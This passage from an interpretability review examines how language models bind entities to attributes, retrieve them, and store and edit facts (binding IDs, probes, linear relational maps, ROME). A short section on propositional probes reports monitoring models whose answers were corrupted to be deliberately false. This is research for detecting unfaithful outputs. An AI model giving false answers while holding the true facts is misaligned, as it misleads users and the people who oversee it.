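Here f represents the word's content and b is the tag, which depends only on the pair's number. The two tags in a pair can differ, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-30B, using sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France". They ran the model on a prompt, changed some of the vectors while holding the others fixed, and then asked where each person lived.

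- **Replacing content.** They replaced the vector at the first country with one from the same place in another prompt. The model then gave Alice the capital of the new country, and its answer about Bob stayed the same.
- **Moving words.** With rotary encoding, a researcher can make a vector appear to be somewhere else without changing the vector itself. When they exchanged the apparent positions of the two people or the two countries, the answers hardly changed.
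- **Swapping tags.** They averaged the difference between second and first entities over 500 samples. The content cancels out, which leaves b_E(1) − b_E(0). Adding this to the first person's vector and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their tags.

The table shows how often the model still gave the original answers after a swap:

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
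|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most informative because the two swaps cancelled out. If the swaps had simply damaged the vectors, two would have done more damage than one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also work across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from other prompts. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task and 80% with tags from sentences about favourite foods, where chance was 33%. Tags from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87%, so a tag does not just mark which sentence a word is in.

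Mixtures of two tags often worked as new tags if they were far enough from the other tags in use, but random vectors did not. In a typical VSA, by contrast, almost any random vector can serve as a role vector.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. They gave Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, a list of labelled options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then replaced the vectors at the end of each option with those from a prompt in which the labels were swapped. This alone swapped the model's answers, even though the words at those positions were the same, so the vectors there must have held the label along with the option. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*.

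### Why adding a tag is not VSA binding

Write s for the first tag and t for the second, and ignore the difference between entity tags and attribute tags. The four vectors are ann + s, paris + s, bob + t and rome + t. If the model added them up, it would get

ann + paris + bob + rome + 2s + 2t

Adding the vectors for Ann, Bob, Paris and Rome gives the same sum whether Ann lives in Paris and Bob in Rome or the other way around. Multiplicatively binding each person to their city before adding preserves the pairings, because ann ∘ paris + bob ∘ rome differs from ann ∘ rome + bob ∘ paris.

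Additive tags therefore work only if the vectors are stored separately, as they are in the cache of a softmax attention layer. On this account, no single vector stores the pair, so the crosstalk that comes from summing pairs doesn't arise. A binding ID is an identifier shared by two tokens.

As noted earlier, the role-changing edits in GPT-OSS are compatible with either scheme.

### Reading propositions from the tags

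Multiplication does come in when the model compares tags. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, assume that there is a matrix H for which b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(j) is large only when k = j. If H also ignores the content of the words, then

Z(e)ᵀ H Z(a) ≈ b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(j)

This has the same form as an attention score, which is also a product of two vectors with a matrix between them. They estimated H in Tulu-2-13B as follows:

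1. Take a prompt with two pairs and move the tags to their midpoint, so that the model can only guess and is right half the time.
2. Add a small vector x to the first entity and y to its attribute. Subtract x and y from the second entity and its attribute.
3. Measure the average probability F(x, y) of the right answers. It rises above one half if x and y work as matching tags.
4. Calculate the second derivative of F, once with respect to x and once with respect to y. If F = ½ + xᵀHy, the result is H.

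The 50 strongest of the 5,120 directions were enough to swap tags. They also worked for a third pair, although the calculation used prompts with only two pairs.

A *propositional probe* combines H with ordinary linear probes. The linear probes find the names, countries, foods and occupations in the text, and H is used to assign each attribute to the name it matches best. The output is a list of facts such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). Feng and colleagues fitted the linear probes on simple template sentences, then tested the method on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. Each text contained six facts about two people. The overlap score below is the number of facts in both the output and the true list, divided by the number in either.

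| Text | Probe, overlap | Probe, all six right | Asking the model, overlap | Asking the model, all six right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 97% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Stories | 0.90 | 55% | 0.98 | 93% |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 | 40% |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.99 | 98% | 0.49 | 7% |

Asking the model usually works better than using the probe, but the probe is much better when something has corrupted the model's answers, which is the case that matters most for monitoring. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, its answers had an overlap of 0 with the facts, while the probe's output still had an overlap of 0.68.

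With three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third. The probe also doesn't detect the relation. It assigns "lives in" because Italy is a country, so it couldn't distinguish where Carol lives from where she was born. Feng and colleagues leave role–filler binding to future work.

### Tags for order and relation

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the tags largely encode each pair's order (first, second and so on) in a small subspace. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that studies commonly find models relying on order, independent of content.

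This is consistent with the experiment in which moving words had little effect. The model computes the order while processing the text and stores it in the vectors, so changing their apparent positions afterwards does not change the stored order.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) added relations. Each person in their texts has several, such as a city of birth and a city of residence, so every city has two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers. When plotted along the top two directions, the cities formed a rough grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

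They then asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is Sean's city of residence. Moving the vector at "Perm" one step along the relation axis lowered the score of Jose's city of residence and raised the score of the city linked to him by the next relation. Large changes along these directions destroyed accuracy, while changes along random directions had little effect.

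The relation number works much like a role, but the grid suggests that the person and relation numbers contribute separately, so that a city's vector is roughly content + person tag + relation tag. As with binding IDs, this sum is enough as long as each city has its own vector. The relation axis reflects meaning as well as order, since relations with similar meanings had similar coordinates. The grid's exact location also differed between topics, and all the main tests used machine-generated text.

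### Two entities in one vector

A stricter test of VSA binding is whether a single vector can hold two pairs at once. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each implying one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. Probes trained on the vectors at the periods identified the current character's trait almost perfectly, and usually the previous character's trait too. The probes for the current and previous characters used nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights.

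Such a vector looks like a small VSA record, with "current" and "previous" as roles and traits as fillers. The model probably doesn't bind them with orthogonal matrices, though. An orthogonal matrix preserves similarity, so if two traits had similar vectors in one role, their vectors would also be similar in the other. But the correlation between the two roles' patterns of similarity was only 0.34. This evidence is indirect, because Bogdan and Lindsey compared the probes' weights, which may differ from the vectors the model writes.

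The model makes limited use of the record. It uses the "previous" part to work out who came after Alice, or whether two neighbouring characters have conflicting traits. To name the tall character, however, it goes back to that character's own tokens. This may explain why many models fail on the following text:

"Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks."

Suppose a prompt says that Alice prepares food, while Bob prepares drinks and consumes food. Two of these pairs share the token "food". A model asked what Bob prepares should answer "drinks". Models as large as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 struggled with such questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. Nobody has shown how those two models do it.

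Models don't seem to combine everything in a prompt into one vector. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on texts in which objects move between seven boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, the vector at the last token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes.

### Three ways to find the answer

Much of the early work used only two or three entity-attribute pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used up to 20 in *Mixing Mechanisms* and found that the order of the pairs alone no longer explains how models retrieve the answer. They tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten tasks.

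Their method relies on pairs of prompts like these:

| Place | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the vector at the last token from the second run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer reveals what that vector contained:

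- **Jam** means that it contained "second place", because Ann is second in the second prompt and jam is second in the original. This is *positional* retrieval.
- **Ale** means that it contained "Ann", who loves ale in the original. This is *lexical* retrieval.
- **Pie** means that it contained a pointer to the word "pie" itself. This is *reflexive* retrieval.
- **Tea** means that the copy made no difference.

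The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the vector might already have contained the word itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which the original prompt never mentions. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So at the earlier layer the vector held only a pointer, which the model could not use if the word was missing from the original prompt.

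A transformer needs something like the reflexive route to answer the question "Who loves tea?" The vector at "Tim" can't contain any information from "tea", because "tea" comes later and attention only reaches backwards. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and follow it when the question mentions tea.

Positional retrieval was the main mechanism at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle of a 20-item list, it explained only about 20% of the answers in the smallest Gemma model. There, the model relied mainly on lexical retrieval if the answer was last in its group, and on reflexive retrieval if it was first. For answers in the middle of a group of three, the model used both.

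Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the score of the item in place i:

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + (a lexical bonus if i = l) + (a reflexive bonus if i = r)

Here p, l and r are the places that the three mechanisms point to, and N is a bell curve around p that is wider in the middle of the list. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional account that put all its probability on place p scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item equal probability. That comparison is rather harsh, since it allows the positional account no uncertainty. The bell curve without the two bonuses scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

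With about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the items, lexical retrieval became weaker, and positional information almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Keys or pointers

Prediction 6 was that a key retrieves the item bound to it, and the rival account was that the model follows a pointer. The experiment with Qwen3.5 could not distinguish between them, but the prompts about Ann and Tim can, and they show that both accounts are partly right. Prediction 6 requires the answer "ale". Only a pointer to second place can explain the answer "jam", because jam belongs to Joe, whom neither question mentions.

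The pointer account is mostly right for short lists and for the beginning and end of long ones. Retrieval by key matters most in the middle of long lists, when the answer comes after the key.

The pattern of errors also supports the pointer account. Where positional retrieval was unreliable, the wrong answers clustered around the position it pointed to. In a VSA record with random codes, crosstalk would make every other stored item about equally likely to be retrieved by mistake. However, longer lists made the positions harder to tell apart, so extra items harm retrieval more than the pointer account predicted for pointers that stay distinct.

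Lexical retrieval may still involve binding. If a model retrieves "ale" from "Ann", the vector at "ale" presumably contains some trace of Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite earlier studies reporting that information about a whole group gathers at its last member. If an attention head writes that trace, the vector is roughly ale + M ann, the same matrix binding that the induction mechanism uses. The claim that no vector stores the pair is therefore true of pure binding IDs but probably not of everything that models do.

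### Training networks from scratch

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated where such abstract representations come from. In their main task, the network completes a word pattern rather than matching entities with attributes. It sees three words that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new words, and has to give the next word in the same pattern. After "red blue red cat dog", the answer is "cat".

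To test for an abstract representation, they averaged the vectors at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts. They then subtracted one average and added the other in a new prompt with different words. The *flip rate* is how often the network then gives the answer that the other pattern requires. They measured it when the network first reached 95% accuracy.

For a network the size of GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. In another experiment, Li and Webb made some words appear only as A or only as B during training. As the share of such words rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%, although the networks still did almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts.

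A network can therefore solve the task without the abstract representation, and tends to when the data allow a shortcut. With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply after much longer training, so the shortcut was not always permanent. A tiny two-layer network never went through the shortcut stage, and with a 50-word vocabulary its flip rate was 96% as soon as it had learned the task.

They also trained networks on a binding task, with sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Here the intervention swapped the average vector for questions about the first pair with the average vector for questions about the second. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with every larger vocabulary. When words always had the same role in training, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%, a smaller drop than in the pattern task.

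### Whether attention is the binding operation

Li and Webb then removed parts of the transformer. In the pattern task, the flip rate was still 100% when a single matrix produced the queries, keys and values. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis that attention is binding, with keys as roles and values as fillers, because in this network a key and its value are the same vector. A plain MLP with no attention also reached 100% in both the pattern task and the binding task.

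Attention is therefore not necessary for this kind of abstract representation, but the MLP may not use binding IDs. Every sequence in the binding task has five words, with the attributes always second and fourth. The MLP receives all the words at once and has separate weights for each position, so it can solve the task by checking whether the last word matches the first or the third and copying the word after the match. The vector that Li and Webb swapped could mean "take the answer from the fourth position", which is a pointer. They acknowledge that how the MLP solves the task is an open question. An MLP of this kind can't apply what it has learned about one position to another, whereas attention uses the same weights at every position and can match pairs wherever they occur.

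In pretrained models, attention helps match entities with attributes. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied texts in which an entity's attribute changes. They found a small group of attention heads that pass on the updated binding and use it to retrieve the new attribute. The binding information appeared in both the queries and the keys of these heads in Gemma models, and mainly in the keys in Llama models.

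Attention heads find matches by comparing queries with keys, so this fits a narrower version of the thesis, that heads use tags to fetch the matching item. This comparison works only because earlier layers have already written matching tags into the vectors. If "binding" means joining two items, most of it happens before the head that retrieves the answer runs.

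## How linear the recall of stored relations is

Prediction 5 was that each relation has one reusable, roughly invertible operator. Researchers have tested a similar idea in pretrained models by checking whether one affine map can take the model's vector for any country to its capital, or another can take its vector for any person to their father. Such a map would replace everything the model computes between reading the subject and giving the answer.

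### Enrichment and extraction

The best-known account of those steps comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They found three stages:

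1. **Enrichment.** Early MLP layers add attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens that best matched this vector also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.
2. **Relation.** Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. Blocking attention from the last token to the relation's words, over a band of layers, lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.
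3. **Extraction.** Somewhat later, attention at the last token retrieves the attribute from the subject's vector. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer.

Extraction involves more than copying the most prominent attribute. When Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the subject's vector just before extraction, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th among roughly 50,000 tokens. The attention heads also seem to store some facts themselves, since in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, the weights of at least one head linked the subject's token to the answer.

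This account looks like a VSA record that early layers write and later layers read. But the evidence for it comes from two old models, and newer ones may use MLPs and attention differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but found that factual associations in Qwen-type models are concentrated more in attention.

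### Adding up separate contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked more closely at how the answer emerges at the last token, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so apart from the rescaling step one can calculate how much each component adds to the score of each possible answer. For attention heads, one can also work out which source token the contribution came from. With the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component contribute:

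- **Subject heads** raise the scores of things related to the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome.
- **Relation heads** raise the scores of many countries, such as Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **MLPs** at the last token also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one.

Italy gets the highest score because it belongs to both groups. The subject heads are active even when their contribution is irrelevant. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", they still raise the score of "basketball".

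This is nearly the same as the attention-only model of Nichani and colleagues, which fails when answers overlap, as Jack's and Alice's cities did. A model that knows such facts must therefore do more than add independent scores. Chughtai and colleagues noticed two possible sources of the missing interaction. The relation sometimes affects where subject heads attend, and information about the subject moves to the relation's tokens before mixed heads read them. They did not study the second process rigorously, and their hand-written dataset was small.

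### The linear relational embedding

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) replaced the whole process with one affine map per relation, a *linear relational embedding* (LRE). Let s be the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer. Let F(s) be the final vector from which the model predicts the answer, given a prompt that expresses the relation. F includes all the layers in between, so it is far from linear. Near a particular subject s₀, however, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

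F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = J s + [F(s₀) − J s₀]

where J is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of each component of F with respect to each component of s. This is only useful if roughly the same J works for other subjects. Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight subjects to get

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

LRE(s) = βWs + b

The factor β is needed because W predicts the direction of change correctly but underestimates its size. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling steps in the model. In four relations they checked, the actual change between two subjects was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W predicted. They chose β = 2.25 for GPT-J.

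*Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which the LRE's top token matches the model's own answer. For GPT-J, average faithfulness over all relations was 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25. It was still 17% with β = 0, where the map returns the same vector for every subject.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only the facts that the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the LRE was faithful for most subjects. Adding a fixed vector to s and fitting a linear regression to eight examples both worked less well. An LRE applied to the subject's embedding also did worse, which fits the idea that earlier layers have to enrich the subject first. For company CEOs, no linear method reached 6% faithfulness, even though GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies.

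They also used the map in reverse to edit the subject's vector. To make GPT-J write that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, they added

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

where o and o′ are the final vectors for "trumpet" and "guitar". W† is a pseudoinverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W, because a full inverse would mostly amplify noise. With the best layer and rank for each relation, edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. This was about as good as replacing the vector for Miles Davis with that of a guitarist, Cat Stevens.

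The model therefore uses the directions that the LRE finds. But the score covers only the edited relation, so we don't know whether the model still gave the right birthplace for Miles Davis after the edit. The inverse also doesn't solve the reversal problem, because it finds a change to a known subject's vector, whereas a reversed question requires the model to find the subject.

LREs can also recover facts that a model stores but doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time for the model to complete. GPT-J gave the true answer for only 2% of 11,891 such prompts, but an LRE applied to the subject's vector gave the true answer for 54%.

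### Operator or record

An LRE resembles matrix binding because both apply a matrix specific to the relation. The constant b has no counterpart in a standard VSA. If we ignore b for now, we can interpret Ws in two ways.

If the relation is an *operator*, W computes the object from whatever identifies the subject. But the subject's vector may already be a *record* of its attributes, like the embeddings in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers, in which case W only unbinds the object that earlier layers stored there.

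A high faithfulness score is consistent with both interpretations. But if the subject's vector is a record, an LRE should work best when the answer is prominent in that vector, and relations that depend on the same stored property should be able to share a matrix. Such sharing would be surprising if each relation had its own operator.

### Decoders that work for several relations

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, studied the maps for many relations together. Vectors in GPT-J have 4,096 components, so each matrix has 16.8 million entries and 47 of them have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues trained one small model to generate all 47 matrices. Leaving out the constant term, its formula is

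object vector = Pₒ C (Pₛs ⊗ Pᵣr)

where r is a vector for the relation. Pₛ and Pᵣ shorten the two input vectors, C combines them, and Pₒ expands the result to full length. If the shortened subject, relation and object vectors have 50, 8 and 50 components, the model has about 462,000 parameters. This is the same general binding formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted to activations, with the subject as filler and the relation as role. The difference is that its output is the answer, whereas theirs was a representation of the pair.

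Versions of the compressed model with under one million parameters were more accurate than LREs computed from Jacobians, which averaged 41%. This comparison favours the compressed model, because it was trained on the correct answers, whereas each Jacobian LRE used only eight examples. Its accuracy was lower for subjects left out of training, averaging 42% on an extended dataset of 79 relations, compared with 30% for always giving the relation's most common answer.

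Christ and colleagues then applied the decoder for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Decoders that output countries often worked on each other's subjects, even when one relation was about landmarks and another about languages. Decoders for the antonyms of nouns and adjectives were also partly interchangeable. Another group included the decoders for chips named after their manufacturers and theorems named after mathematicians, where the decoder can copy part of the subject's name. The same pattern of groups appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

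Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract broad properties, such as "country of", rather than specific relations. Some of their examples are weaker evidence for this than others. Three relations about gender stereotypes scored around 65% in every combination, but the only answers were "man" and "woman", so guessing would do fairly well. The relations they expected to share an "age" property did not form a group.

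They also withheld a quarter of the relations to see whether the small model could generate decoders for new ones. It succeeded only when a new relation was so similar to a familiar one that their decoders were practically interchangeable. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", the model averaged 96% on withheld ones. The operator interpretation is most plausible here, because a vector that represents the size of a number would be enough to calculate the answer, whereas a country's name gives no general way to calculate its capital.

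### Frequency and prominence

If a model has to put the answer into the subject's vector first, how often the subject and answer occurred together in training should matter. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this with 25 factual relations in GPT-J and the OLMo models, whose training data are public. In OLMo-7B, a relation's success rate for edits with the inverse LRE correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects occurred together. Success rates averaged over 90% for relations above a count of about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this was true even early in training.

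A model can also recall a fact accurately without a good linear map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. Edits for this relation worked only 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues do not establish how the model recalls these facts.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, looked for the answer directly in the subject's vector. In OLMo-3-7B, LRE faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals, 40% for currencies and 7.5% for fathers. They built an *entity lens* to see whether such differences come from the relation or from the subject's vector. It also uses averaged Jacobians, but takes them from the prompt "[subject] is known for", which doesn't mention any of the relations. In its main version, the output for a subject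 with vector s is

average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are the vectors of other entities of the same type, such as other countries. Rohweder and colleagues then checked how highly this output ranked the answer that the model gives when asked about, say, the capital or the father. The median rank was about 7th for capitals and about 5,000th for fathers.

Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with LRE faithfulness (rank correlation ρ = 0.74). The correlation rose to 0.78 after controlling for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer's token is. So the model's associations with the subject alone, without the relation, largely predict how well a relation's linear map will work.

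The result is less clear in the six other models tested, where the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, it varied from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt, and applying the unembedding directly to the subject's vector gave a higher correlation, 0.79. Geva and colleagues' measure of enrichment, the share of top tokens related to the subject, did not predict faithfulness in any of the seven models. Many of a vector's top tokens can therefore be related to the subject even when the answer to a particular question is not easy to read out.

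The lens is also a weak predictor for individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between an answer's prominence and how easily the LRE recovered it was only 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues partly blame the dataset. For example, the lens linked the actor Rolf Thommessen to whistleblowing, apparently because a law firm has the same name. Factors other than prominence also matter at the level of relations. The LREs for fathers did much worse than the lens predicted, probably because nearly every person has a different father and there are hundreds of names to choose from.

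### Which answer counts as right

These studies all measure how well a linear map predicts an answer, but they use different reference answers:

| Study | The map has to match |
|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | The model's own answer, using only facts it gets right |
| Rohweder and colleagues, main results | The model's own answer, right or wrong |
| Christ and colleagues | The correct answer |
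| Valer and colleagues | The model's probabilities for a few allowed answers |

GPT-J gave the correct answer for only 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, so a map that reproduced its answers perfectly would fail on about half of them under Christ and colleagues' scoring. This may partly explain why the same kind of LRE averaged 59% in Hernandez and colleagues' study and 41% in Christ and colleagues'. Another possible reason is that Christ and colleagues' formula for the Jacobian method has no factor β. Without β, Hernandez and colleagues' average was 43%.

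Using the model's own answer is the better test of how a model works. The 7.5% for fathers means that the LRE usually failed to reproduce even OLMo's wrong guesses. But a high score may not mean much if many answers begin with the same token. When OLMo was asked where people went to university, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map could match that token without identifying any institution.

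The Jacobian method can miss a linear map, so a low score does not prove that a relation is nonlinear. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to match a model's probabilities for questions about sentences, such as whether they were in the past, present or future tense. They found linear structure that LREs had missed. But choosing among three tenses is much easier than choosing among hundreds of CEOs, so the result may not extend to the relations on which LREs did worst.

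A high linearity score, in turn, may be weak evidence about the mechanism. *All or None* (2024) formally defines relational linearity and, according to Rohweder and colleagues' summary, shows that under suitable conditions either every model with the same output probabilities has this property or none does. Two such models could therefore store their facts in quite different ways and still be equally linear.

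### Swapping the parts of the map

The most direct evidence on prediction 5 comes from an experiment in which Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant b from one LRE with the matrix W from another. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and computed one LRE for capitals and another for largest cities. They did the same for 24 athletes, with sport and playing position as the two relations. The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave for the relation that supplied the constant.

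| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Entity lens instead of matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

Combining the constant for capitals with the matrix for largest cities produced as many capitals as the original LRE. If the matrix were the relation's operator, this combination should have given "Sydney" for Australia, or at least stopped giving "Canberra". The relation therefore seems to be mostly in the constant, which has no counterpart in matrix binding. The matrix supplies information about the subject, and even a lens that never used the relation could often replace it.

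The matrices are not completely interchangeable. One computed from a prompt about currencies gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The samples are also small, and Rohweder and colleagues chose β partly using some of the same subjects.

These results look like the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues described. The constant raises the scores of capitals, the matrix raises the scores of Australian things, and both raise Canberra's. This works because Canberra is a capital whichever country the question is about. It would not work for Jack and Alice, because each of their cities is both a birthplace and a workplace. Rohweder and colleagues say that fathers and mothers would be the strongest test, because the answers are of the same kind, but the LREs for those relations almost never give the right answer.

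### From operators to records

Prediction 5 therefore does poorly as a claim about stored facts. Many relations have a usable linear map, but its matrix often works for related relations too, and its success depends heavily on what the subject's vector already contains. The main rival, lookup by nonlinear units, explains how that vector could get its contents, since early MLPs can recognise a subject and add its attributes without any general rule for the relation. But lookup alone did not predict that a linear map could read out so many of those attributes.

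The VSA interpretation still consistent with the evidence is the record, in which the model first fills in the subject's vector and later reads out one of its slots. It fits the enrichment stage, the effect of training frequency and the success of the entity lens. It also fits the records that Ravfogel and colleagues found in small trained transformers, and the partial signs of such records in larger models.

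Even so, these slots may not be roles in the VSA sense. A vector that bundled Australia's attributes would be enough to answer a question about its continent, provided only one of those attributes was a continent. Binding is needed when a subject has two attributes of the same kind, such as a person's birthplace and workplace, and nothing about the attributes themselves shows which is which. The swaps Ravfogel and colleagues made in small models test for this. The same edit in a pretrained model, changing only the birthplace of people who worked in another city, would show whether its records contain bound pairs or only a bundle of attributes.

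## Editing stored facts

If a weight matrix stores facts as a sum of bound pairs, the way to change a fact is to subtract the old pair and add the new one. Let k be the key for Mexico, with length 1, v the value stored with it, and v′ the value that should replace v. Then

W ← W − vkᵀ + v′kᵀ = W + (v′ − v)kᵀ

McCoy and colleagues edited activations in this way, one role–filler pair at a time, but those changes lasted for only one prompt, whereas a change to W is permanent. The v that a trained model has learned isn't known in advance, so an editor first has to compute it as Wk. The editor then adds (v′ − Wk)kᵀ to W, which is the correction rule that Schlag and colleagues use for linear attention, with β = 1.

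### ROME

The best-known editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), makes almost exactly this change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat the output weights of one MLP layer as a linear associative memory, a model that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each published in 1972. The key is the activity of the layer's hidden neurons at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over texts in which different random words precede the name. The value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream at that token.

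To derive the edit, let the columns of K be all the keys and the columns of V their values, and let C = KKᵀ. Suppose training has minimized the squared error of WK ≈ V, which implies WC = VKᵀ. The edited matrix W′ should keep this error small, but it must return v′ for the key k.

1. Minimising the error under the constraint W′k = v′ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be determined.
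2. Subtracting WC = VKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.
3. Inserting this into W′k = v′ gives Λ = (v′ − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The full edit is therefore

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

| Part of the edit | VSA rule | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| What it removes | v, the old value | Wk, whatever the layer returns now, including crosstalk |
| What it adds | v′ | v′ |
| Direction that triggers the change | k | C⁻¹k |
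| Scale | 1, because k has length 1 | 1/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so that k returns exactly v′ |

If the keys are spread evenly over all directions, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out, so the two rules agree. Otherwise C⁻¹ corrects for overlap between keys. Any edit of the form (v′ − Wk)uᵀ shifts the output for another key kᵢ by (u·kᵢ)(v′ − Wk), which is crosstalk caused by the edit. Among all vectors u with u·k = 1, ROME uses the one that minimizes the sum of the squared overlaps (u·kᵢ)². With as many linearly independent keys as dimensions, u has no overlap with the other keys and is exactly the unbinding vector that Smolensky and colleagues use when roles are not orthogonal. With more keys than dimensions, some overlap usually remains.

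### An example in two dimensions

Suppose Mexico's key is (1, 0) and the edit should change its currency from the peso to the euro. If Japan's key is (0, 1), C is the identity matrix and both rules use u = (1, 0). After the edit, Mexico's key returns the euro and Japan's key still returns the yen.

Now let Japan's key be (0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.6 with Mexico's. The VSA rule still uses u = (1, 0), so Japan returns yen + 0.6(euro − peso). For ROME, the calculation is

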